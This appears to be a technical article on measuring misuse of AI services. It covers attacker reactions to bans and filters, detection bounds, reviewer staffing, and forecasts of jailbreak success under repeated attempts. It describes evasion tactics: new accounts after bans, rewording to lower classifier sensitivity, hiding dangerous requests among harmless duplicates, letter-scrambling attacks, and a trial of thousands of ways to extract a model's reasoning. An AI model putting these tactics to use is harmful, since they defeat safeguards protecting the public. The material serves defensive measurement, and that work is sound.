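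The same procedure can include classifier error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a classifier to find similar pairs across different reviews of 82 scientific papers. In each of 10,000 repetitions, it redrew whole papers, drew new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity from their margins of error, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. A developer could do the same with campaigns instead of papers, provided it also redraws the calibration data by campaign.

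Resampling can't produce a campaign that the record doesn't contain. If a 30-day record from the compound Poisson example contains no campaigns, every resample gives about 1,000 requests a day. The zero-event bound is more useful here, since it gives a 95% upper bound of 3/30 campaigns a day, or one every ten days. If campaigns elsewhere or in earlier records averaged 40,000 requests, the mean could be as high as 5,000 requests a day.

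## What happens to the estimate when attackers react?

An estimated arrival rate holds only for the model, policy and period it came from, because attackers react when a developer releases a model, tightens a filter or bans accounts. The same reactions can change the share of harmful requests that the developer detects, so detections can fall because attackers send fewer harmful requests or because the developer detects a smaller share of them.

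### Reactions that Anthropic has reported

The most detailed public accounts of attackers reacting are in two Anthropic reports from 2026. In February, Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer that counted arrivals separately for each model would have seen the campaign nearly halve in a day on the older models, even if its total size stayed the same.

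Bans can have equally short-lived effects. In September, Anthropic said it had banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and that the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. In May, it had banned the operator of a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

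Other attackers changed models. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, and gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the attempt. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic still received the requests to Opus 4.6, but not those sent to the other company's model.

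One company first ran a trial of over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to make Claude reveal its internal reasoning. Most failed, and the company then built a larger campaign using only the methods that worked. If Anthropic had measured its defences on the trial alone, they would have looked very effective, but the result would have been a poor guide to how well they would work against the campaign.

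Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show how attackers can react but not how often they do.

### Four effects behind one falling count

Attackers can react to a new filter or a wave of bans in four ways. They can give up (deterrence), take their requests to another service (displacement), replace banned accounts with new ones (substitution), or change their requests or their route so that the developer detects fewer of the requests (concealment).

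One attacker can do several of these at once. The operator of the life-science platform opened new accounts, sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and routed traffic through a service that keeps no copy of conversations. None of Anthropic's cases is a clear example of deterrence, but an attacker who gives up leaves little to investigate, so deterrence may be more common than it appears from the reports.

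Suppose 4,000 harmful requests arrive each day and the developer's classifier has a sensitivity of 80%, which gives 3,200 detections. If attackers find wording that cuts the sensitivity to 40%, detections fall to 1,600 although nothing else has changed. Each of the other effects can produce the same count:

| Effect | Arrivals per day | Share detected | Detections per day | Requests sent elsewhere |
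|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 | 0 |
| Displacement | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Substitution | 4,000 | 40% | 1,600 | 0 |
| Concealment | 4,000 | 40% | 1,600 | 0 |

The substitution figures are based on the assumptions that the developer finds these requests by watching accounts it already suspects, and that half the traffic moves to accounts it doesn't suspect. If the developer detects requests from their text alone, new accounts don't change the count.

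Stricter enforcement can make violations harder to detect. Heyes (1994) makes this point about companies that break environmental rules. How easily an inspector can catch them depends partly on what they do to hide their activities, so a model of enforcement shouldn't treat the chance of detection as fixed.

Enforcement can also raise the count, for instance when attackers retry refused requests. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) warns that the prevalence of violating posts may increase in the days after a platform removes some and notifies their authors.

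### What police seizures did to attack services

Researchers have observed several of these effects separately in the market for DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers can order them from websites for a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after police seized the web addresses of 48 of these services in December 2022, about half of those then operating.

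Twenty-three of the services never came back, and two of those explicitly gave up. The other 25 returned under new addresses after a median of 19 hours. Visits to the replacement sites were 80–90% below the earlier level, so anyone looking only at web traffic would have concluded that the success was lasting.

But Vu and colleagues also had records of the attacks themselves, and the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. They suggest that new services may have taken over the customers, or that customers may have changed their methods. After police seized 11 services in May 2023, all of them returned, and the number of attacks showed no clear fall. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues had also found only a temporary drop after police seized 15 such sites in 2018.

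An AI developer can usually see how many requests reach its own service, but not how much fraud or hacking continues with another company's model.

### Bounds instead of a single number

If the developer doesn't know the detection probability, it can report a range of arrival rates:

$$\frac{\text{detections}}{\text{highest detection probability}} \le \text{arrivals} \le \frac{\text{detections}}{\text{lowest detection probability}}$$

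If every detection is correct, 1,000 detections a day and a detection probability between 20% and 90% imply between about 1,100 and 5,000 arrivals a day. If as few as 70% of detections might be correct, the lower bound drops to about 780.

The detection probability has to cover every way harmful requests enter the count. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and open sources. A count that combines these sources could fall because a partner stopped sending tips.

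Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when most people who got tested had symptoms. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, call it misguided to report single estimates that depend on poorly justified assumptions. They assumed only that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, that positive results were correct, and that 10–40% of people with negative results were infected. For Illinois, where about 0.5% of people had been tested by April 6, 2020, these assumptions put the share infected by then between 0.1% and 51.7%.

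That interval accurately reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to be of much use, and nearly all of its width comes from the untested people. A developer that knows little about its unflagged traffic has the same problem. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) gets much tighter bounds by assuming more about who gets tested, but acknowledges that the added assumptions make the bounds less credible.

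Bounds on the change in arrivals can be even less informative than bounds on the number of arrivals. Suppose detections fall from 1,000 to 600 a day. If the detection probability could be anywhere from 20% to 90% both before and after, the change in arrivals could be anywhere from an 87% fall to a 170% rise. If the developer can assume that detection didn't improve, arrivals fell by at most 40%. That assumption is reasonable when the filters stayed the same and only the attackers adapted.

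### What narrows the bounds

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of unflagged traffic. Suppose the service with 1,000 detections a day receives 10 million requests, and reviewers find 10 harmful ones in a random sample of 100,000 that the system didn't flag. The estimate is then about 1,000 missed requests a day, with a 95% range of roughly 480 to 1,840. Adding the 1,000 detections narrows the bounds on arrivals from 1,100–5,000 to about 1,480–2,840.

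*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses the same kind of sample to count what a moderation system missed. But audits may not work for every kind of harm. According to *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, prevalence can't measure some severe but rare problems, such as those involving child safety.

Language models make large audits affordable, but in an audit of about 100,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, a model that wrongly labels one harmless request in 10,000 would add about 10 false findings. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat an unexpected rise in Pinterest's figures as suspect at first. They label the same items again and send the ones that most affect the estimate to experts. They also use the audit labels only for measurement, not enforcement, so an attacker can't learn from a ban what the audit caught.

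Staff can measure the detection probability by planting test requests. If they send 200 harmful requests through ordinary-looking accounts and the system flags 120, the detection probability is 60%, give or take 7 points. With 1,000 detections a day, that implies about 1,500 to 1,900 harmful requests a day. This range is too narrow, because staff can only plant the kinds of requests they have thought of, while an attacker who has tested thousands of variants will send the ones that the system misses.

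A staggered policy change can show how attackers respond to a new filter. Suppose the developer turns the filter on for a random half of its customers and keeps an older classifier running in the background for everyone, so that harmful requests are counted the same way in both halves. Before the change, the older classifier found 500 harmful requests a day in each half. If it now finds 300 in the half with the new filter and still 500 in the other, attackers probably dropped, took elsewhere or disguised about 200 requests a day. If it finds 300 in the half with the filter and 700 in the other, attackers probably just moved to accounts without the filter.

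The comparison can't show whether attackers were deterred or moved to another company, and wording that gets past the new filter may also get past the old classifier. According to *Evaluating Policies Early in a Pandemic* (2020), a study of policy effects when tests miss many cases, bounds on the total number of cases are usually extremely wide without further assumptions.

Police used a geographic version of this design against DDoS attacks. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements warning people in the UK that such attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues cite earlier research that found attacks on UK targets stayed flat while attacks on other countries kept rising. This is fairly good evidence that the advertisements deterred attackers, although it depends on people in the UK mostly attacking UK targets. The effect disappeared soon after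 the advertisements stopped.

Relabelling old logs helps separate a change in traffic from a change in the classifier. If the classifier found 1,000 harmful requests a day in March, and an improved version finds 1,800 a day in both the September logs and the March logs, the apparent 80% growth in misuse may be due entirely to the better classifier. The new count also raises the lower bound for March to 1,800 a day, provided the detections are correct.

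Dobi and colleagues keep track of policy and prompt versions and periodically relabel old samples for this reason. But relabelling can mislead in the other direction and make misuse appear to decline, because a classifier that has learned from last spring's attacks will probably catch those better than this autumn's. Relabelling also requires the old text, which may not exist for the traffic that matters most, since the life-science platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that don't retain data.

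Data from other providers are the best way to tell displacement from deterrence. If one company's daily count falls by 2,000 while another's rises by the same amount, and the accounts share payment details or infrastructure, the attackers probably moved. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, but these mostly help find known attackers again. To compare totals, the companies would also need to use the same definition of a harmful request. No provider has logs of models that attackers download and run on their own computers.

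### A lasting change or a single burst

To judge whether a change has lasted, the developer has to compare the counts with what it would have expected without the change. Vu and colleagues did this with an interrupted time series. They fitted a negative binomial regression to two years of weekly attack counts, with terms for the long-term trend, the time of year and the weeks after each wave of seizures. The coefficients for the first wave imply these falls:

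| Source of the attack counts | Fall compared with expected level | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy computers) | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot (decoy computers) | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| Netscout (network security company), UDP attacks | 16% | 4% to 26% |
| The attack services' own figures | 13% | 5% to 20% |

UDP attacks are the type most associated with these services. Attacks fell in all four sources, but the estimates differ by a factor of three. The seizures came shortly before Christmas, when attacks often decline, and two of the four sources show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues so treat the estimated effect as an upper limit. They also chose the length of the effect partly by trying different start and end dates, which makes a significant result more likely than the intervals suggest.

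A developer that checked its counts four weeks after a similar change would have seen a clear fall and might have declared success just before the counts recovered. Developers should therefore decide in advance how long to wait before judging a change, and the wait should be longer than most campaigns last.

Bursts make lasting changes much harder to detect. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the smallest change that a comparison of two separate weeks would detect 80% of the time, using the usual 5% significance level:

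$$\text{smallest detectable change} \approx 2.8 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{7}} \times \text{daily standard deviation}$$

At Pinterest, the smallest detectable change is typically 5% to 6.5% of the average. In the compound Poisson example, with 3,000 harmful requests a day on average and a standard deviation of about 8,900, it is about 13,000 requests a day, so the average would have to more than quintuple before the developer could expect to notice within a week. To detect a 50% change, the developer would need to compare periods of about 550 days each. These are best-case figures, because the formula assumes that days are independent.

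Separating campaigns from other traffic makes the problem easier. In that example, background requests average 1,000 a day with a standard deviation of only 32, so the developer could detect a change of about 5% from one week to the next. For campaigns, the developer can compare how many start in each period. It would normally expect 4.5 in 90 days, and would see nine or more by chance only about 4% of the time.

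Suppose detections rise from 1,000 to 1,600 a day and stay there for a month. If one campaign accounts for the extra 600, the increase will probably end when the campaign does. If the extra requests come from hundreds of unconnected people and continue after the news story or forum post that might have prompted them, the increase will probably last longer.

### Does adaptation make any base rate meaningless?

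Risk analysts have argued about how to treat attackers who react since the US Department of Homeland Security began estimating the probability of bioterrorist attacks. A National Research Council committee objected that terrorists observe defences and adapt, so analysts shouldn't treat their choices like random events. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, reply that every probability depends on what the analyst knows. An analyst can estimate the probability of an attack under current defences, then reassess it when those defences change. Ezell and colleagues suggest presenting the old and new estimates together, because it is hard to tell whether attackers have noticed the change.

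*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that estimates of attack probabilities can mislead defenders when attackers can use them. Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks by probability, and an attacker who knows the ranking always picks the one in the middle. The attacks ranked most likely then never happen. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the defender thinks is most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even a random one. In a separate reply, Brown and Cox (2011) conclude that an estimate attackers use can be less accurate than a random guess.

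The problem can arise even if the estimate never leaks. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, so the defender expects B and defends only against it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, it will switch to A when B would fail, which is 40% of the time. Splitting the defence between the two plans then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B. Brown and Cox recommend considering every attack probability that fits what the defender knows, and choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad.

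Their objection is serious for forecasts, and the trial of 12,000 requests shows that some attackers do this kind of research on AI models. It is also a reason not to publish detection rates for each type of misuse, because attackers could use them to choose the types that are detected least often. But the objection doesn't apply to a count of past requests, because what attackers do in April can't change how many harmful requests arrived in March.

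Most people in Kireyev's chat logs dropped the conversation after a refusal, so a new filter will probably change the background rate from such users less than the rate from organised campaigns. A developer can use last month's background rate as a provisional forecast, but for campaigns it should plan for a range of rates and measure again after each new model, filter or large wave of bans.

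## How do bursts change review staffing and the risk of a successful attack?

A review team staffed for the average number of flagged requests will miss many more of them when they arrive in bursts. But bursts can also lower the chance that at least one attack succeeds. A thousand attempts at one aim may be much less likely to produce a success than a thousand attempts at different aims, even if the average success rate is the same.

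### Peakedness and Hayward's approximation

Suppose a developer's classifiers flag 48 requests an hour and each takes a reviewer 15 minutes on average. That is 12 erlangs of work. If the developer has 20 reviewers and requests flagged while all 20 are busy go unreviewed, the Erlang B formula implies that about 1% of flagged requests are missed when arrivals are Poisson.

Telephone engineers account for bursts with a measure called peakedness, *z*. It is the variance of the number of busy reviewers divided by the mean, calculated as if the desk had unlimited reviewers and every item were picked up immediately. Peakedness is 1 for Poisson arrivals and higher for bursty ones.

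Unlike the index of dispersion, peakedness depends on how long reviews take. If 30 items arrive over an hour, their reviews hardly overlap when each takes one minute, but many are open at once when each takes an hour. To measure peakedness, a developer can replay its log with a typical review time for each flagged item, count how many reviews would have been open at each moment, and divide the variance of those counts by their mean.

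Around 1959, the telephone engineer W. S. Hayward found a simple way to use this number. He divided both the load *E* and the number of servers *m* by the peakedness before applying Erlang B:

$$\text{share that finds no free reviewer} \approx B\left(\frac{E}{z}, \frac{m}{z}\right)$$

Virtamo derives this in *Overflow Traffic* by replacing the bursty traffic with Poisson traffic whose occupied capacity has the same mean and variance. Both match only if each replacement job occupies *z* servers. At a peakedness of 4, the 12 erlangs become 3 erlangs of jobs that need four reviewers each, and the desk has room for five such jobs.

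| Peakedness | Load and reviewers in the formula | Items that find no free reviewer | Reviewers needed to keep this below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 20 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 2 | 6 and 10 | 4.3% | 25 |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | 11.0% | 32 |

With the same average workload, the desk would miss about 11 of a day's 1,152 items at a peakedness of 1 and about 127 at a peakedness of 4. Dividing the number of reviewers by the peakedness often gives a fraction, but Virtamo gives a version of Erlang B that accepts fractions.

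A small part of the traffic can produce most of the peakedness. For independent sources, the means and variances of the busy counts add. If unconnected users account for 8 erlangs at a peakedness of 1, and campaigns account for 4 erlangs at a peakedness of 10, the total is 12 erlangs with a variance of 48, so the peakedness is 4. The formula then gives a loss of 11% for the whole desk, but it doesn't show how that loss divides between campaigns and everyone else.

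### When the approximation is poor

*Congestion in Blocking Systems* (1980), a Bell Labs paper, calls Hayward's approximation "surprisingly accurate" for telephone calls that overflow from a full group of lines to another group. In an example from Virtamo, 5 erlangs of calls arrive at five lines, and the overflow goes to a single extra line. That line is actually busy for 67% of the overflow calls, compared with estimates of 64% from Hayward's approximation and 59% from uncorrected Erlang B.

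The Bell Labs paper also warns that peakedness doesn't describe traffic completely. Two streams with the same load and peakedness can overload a desk to different degrees. If flagged items arrive in simultaneous batches of seven, the batches arrive at random, and review times are exponential, the peakedness is exactly 4. With 20 reviewers, an exact calculation for this case gives a loss of 14.6%, while the approximation gives 11.0%. Keeping the loss below 1% takes 34 reviewers, compared with 32 under the approximation.

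Hayward's approximation is least useful for rare bursts that last much longer than a review. On the invented day, the large actor sent 450 harmful requests an hour for two hours. If the classifier flagged all of them, they alone would create a load of about 112 erlangs, and 20 reviewers could handle at most 18% of it. But the day's 1,000 harmful requests average 10.4 erlangs, for which Erlang B predicts a loss of 0.3%. The approximation would raise that figure a lot, but it would still average the two overloaded hours with 22 quiet ones.

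Planners sometimes fix the peakedness and search for the load that a given team could handle while keeping the loss rate at a low target. *The Limit of the Blocking as Offered Load Decreases With Fixed Peakedness* (1982) reports that algorithms based on a related method sometimes fail to find an answer, especially when peakedness is high. One reason is that the loss rate may stay above the target however far the load is reduced.

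Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study a staffing problem closer to campaigns, at a centre whose staff help driverless cars remotely. When a car approaches a situation it can't handle, it sends the centre its current state and asks for help. Software then simulates a batch of scenarios that the car might face, and many operators work on them at once. Daw and colleagues calculate the chance that the work exceeds capacity by modelling the workload as a level that jumps when a batch arrives and falls as operators finish. In their analysis, the batch size and the number of operators grow in proportion, so a team facing batches twice as large needs about twice as many people. They caution that when batches are infrequent, a normal approximation can misjudge the chance of extreme overload, which is the risk that matters for review staffing.

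### If flagged items can wait

Many review desks keep a queue, so bursts delay items instead of causing them to be dropped. With a load of 12 erlangs, 20 reviewers and Poisson arrivals, the average item waits about three seconds. If the same items arrive in batches of seven, the average wait is about two minutes.

*Non-Markovian Queues and Approximations* gives a common rule for such cases. It multiplies the Poisson wait by the average of two squared coefficients of variation, one for the gaps between arrivals and one for review times. For the batches of seven, these are 13 and 1, so the rule gives seven times the Poisson wait, or about 19 seconds, while the true wait is two minutes. The rule assumes the gaps are independent, which they aren't here, and it works better for desks that are nearly always busy than for one that is busy 60% of the time.

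A long burst leaves a backlog that averages describe poorly. If the 20 reviewers queued everything on the invented day, they would finish about 160 items during the two-hour burst and have roughly 750 left at the end. Clearing these would take nearly ten hours at 80 reviews an hour, with about four new items still arriving each hour. The attacker may have finished before a reviewer reaches the later items.

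A developer could set a deadline for reviewing each item. Queueing theorists model missed deadlines as customers who lose patience and leave. *Approximations for Heavily Loaded G/GI/n + GI Queues* (Liu, Whitt and Yu, 2016) gives formulas for busy queues of this kind that don't require Poisson arrivals.

### More reviewers or fewer items

The simplest way to handle bursts is to keep spare reviewers, but this is expensive. At a peakedness of 4, a desk with 32 reviewers would use only 12 of them on average. The other 20 would need useful work that they can drop at short notice, such as auditing unflagged traffic.

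Grouping near-duplicates usually requires fewer reviewers. If each batch of seven consists of variants of one text, the developer can treat it as a single case. Even if a case takes 30 minutes instead of 15, the load falls from 12 erlangs to about 3.4. The cases also arrive independently, so Erlang B applies without a correction, and nine reviewers keep the loss below 1%. But an attacker who knows about the grouping could hide a more dangerous request among harmless-looking copies, so reviewers should read the variants that differ most from the rest and any that the model answered.

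The third option is to review by campaign, so that one person or team handles all the accounts that seem to belong together. Reviewers can then see a purpose that no single request reveals, and stopping the campaign also prevents its later requests. The drawback is that one investigation may take an hour and another a month.

Keeping some reviewers off campaigns entirely helps protect the review of other users' requests. In the example with 8 erlangs from unconnected users, reserving 15 of the 20 reviewers for those users would keep their loss at about 0.9%, however large the campaigns were. The other five could investigate campaigns as cases instead of reading every item.

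### The chance of at least one success

If every attempt has the same independent chance *q* of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each of a thousand independent attempts has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. Now suppose that all thousand pursue a single aim. One aim in ten is achievable, with a 5% chance of success per attempt, and the model never gives a useful answer to the others. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one success is only about 10%, because a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce a success if the aim is achievable, and more attempts don't help if it isn't.

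Most real traffic is somewhere in between:

| How the 1,000 attempts are divided | Chance of at least one success | Aims achieved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 aims, one attempt each | 99% | 5.0 |
| 100 aims, 10 attempts each | 98% | 4.0 |
| 10 aims, 100 attempts each | 65% | 1.0 |
| One aim, 1,000 attempts | 10% | 0.1 |

If nobody stopped after succeeding, every row would have five harmful answers on average. The last row would usually have none and occasionally about 50. A developer that knows only the average success rate and the total number of attempts can't tell these cases apart. It also needs the number of attempts per aim, which the retry multiplier estimates.

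Repetition lowers the risk only because some aims never succeed, and attackers waste repeated attempts on them. If every aim were achievable at 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 99% in all four rows. Harm can still be high when the chance of any success is low, because the one aim that a determined actor pursues a thousand times may be much more dangerous than the others.

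### Predicting success after many attempts

A developer can try to measure how much aims differ. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful query has its own success probability per attempt, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution across queries. The Beta is a flexible family for numbers between 0 and 1, with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The share of queries that succeed at least once in *N* attempts is then approximately

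$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The smaller *α* is, the more queries have a success probability close to zero, and the more slowly additional attempts pay off. To make a prediction, Feng and colleagues try each query *n* times, estimate *α* from the number of successes, and extrapolate from the share that has succeeded so far:

$$\text{share after } N = 1 - (1 - \text{share after } n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

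If 80% of queries have succeeded after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, the formula predicts 92% after 1,000.

The test used 159 harmful queries from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with three automated attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two classifiers that judged success. For each of the 12 combinations, 10,000 attempts per query established the true rates. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method uses each query's observed success rate directly, so it treats a query that failed 100 times as one that will always fail. Its predictions were wrong by 12.04 points.

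Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, the worst by about six points, so a developer relying on them would more often underestimate the risk than overestimate it. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many queries had success rates near 0 or 1.

The study also gives a real example of a misleading average. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as judge, an attack that randomly scrambles letters and capitalisation succeeded less often on the first attempt than one that adds a specially generated ending to the prompt. The scrambling attack was ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the queries, compared with 75% for the other. The models tested are small or older, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but attack rankings could reverse in the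 same way.

Feng and colleagues add a second group for queries that never succeed, with a success probability of exactly zero. If that group makes up 90% of queries, as in the single-aim example, the success rate levels off at 10%. A hundred failed attempts aren't enough to tell a probability of zero from one of 1 in 10,000, and the difference would matter a great deal over 100,000 attempts.

### Streams that mix harmless and harmful prompts

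In an appendix, Feng and colleagues extend the model to live traffic in which each prompt is harmful with probability *p*. They consider two extremes. In the first, each harmful prompt pursues a randomly chosen aim, and the chance of at least one success in *N* prompts should be

$$1 - \left(1 - p\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^N$$

The printed formula omits *p*, so it would treat all the traffic as harmful. In the second, every harmful prompt in the period has the same aim, and for large *N* the chance is given by the Beta formula above with *Np* attempts instead of *N*.

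The two cases can give quite different probabilities of success. With *α* at 0.4, *β* at 4 and an expected 1,000 harmful prompts, success is practically certain in the first case and about 89% likely in the second. Feng and colleagues derive these results but don't test them on live traffic or in simulation.

Neither extreme describes campaigns. Both assume that each prompt is harmful independently of the one before, so the number of harmful prompts in a month hardly varies. To handle campaigns, the model needs to know how many start and how many attempts each one makes per aim. If campaigns start independently at rate *c* per day, and each has a chance *s* of succeeding, then the chance of at least one success in *T* days is

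$$1 - e^{-cTs}$$

If a campaign arrives every 20 days on average and each has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% in a 30-day month and 84% in a year. The Beta model can estimate *s*, the chance that a campaign succeeds, from the number of attempts per campaign, which is available from linked logs.

The Beta model assumes that an aim's success probability stays the same across attempts, but attackers learn from failures and keep the methods that work. Feng and colleagues found that the predictions were less accurate when the number of attempts varied between aims, but they assigned those numbers at random. In real logs, people may persist longest with the aims that are hardest to achieve or whose answers are most valuable.

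### Forecasting the most dangerous query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) focuses on the queries most likely to get a harmful answer instead of fitting a distribution to all queries. A model's answers to the same query vary, so even a query it normally refuses may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. The more queries a service receives, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them tends to be.

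Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests how the highest probability should grow with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard distributions for maxima. The score that one query in *n* exceeds should then rise linearly with log *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. For example, if the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000, the line predicts about 0.6% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

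The test of the method used 100,000 queries, written by a language model, for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to estimate the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would produce a target output. In most tests, the target was one specific harmful sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

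The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Results were better in a smaller test of whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers contained a key piece of information, where the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.17 on average.

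Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model responds once to each query. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. That chance could be high even when no single query reliably produced a harmful answer, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

All of these forecasts assume that test queries and live queries are independent draws from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model, and suggest using past traffic or a small trial release to make the test queries realistic. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while real services receive billions of queries.

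Campaigns break the assumption of independent draws in two ways. If 90,000 queries consist of 90 campaigns that each send 1,000 copies of one text, the service has received only 90 different queries. In the example above, the most effective of them would have about a 0.01% chance of success per attempt, not the 2% that the line predicts for 90,000 independent queries. But the attacker sends that query 1,000 times, which gives a 10% chance of at least one success. If an attacker instead tests many wordings and sends only the best ones, the line's prediction is too low, because the live queries are much more dangerous than the test set.

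A version for campaigns would treat each past campaign as one draw. The developer would calculate each campaign's chance of getting at least one harmful answer across all its attempts, then extrapolate over the number of campaigns instead of the number of queries. This would require records of many campaigns. A service that sees one campaign every 20 days would have only about 18 after a year, so the ten highest scores would be more than half of its data.
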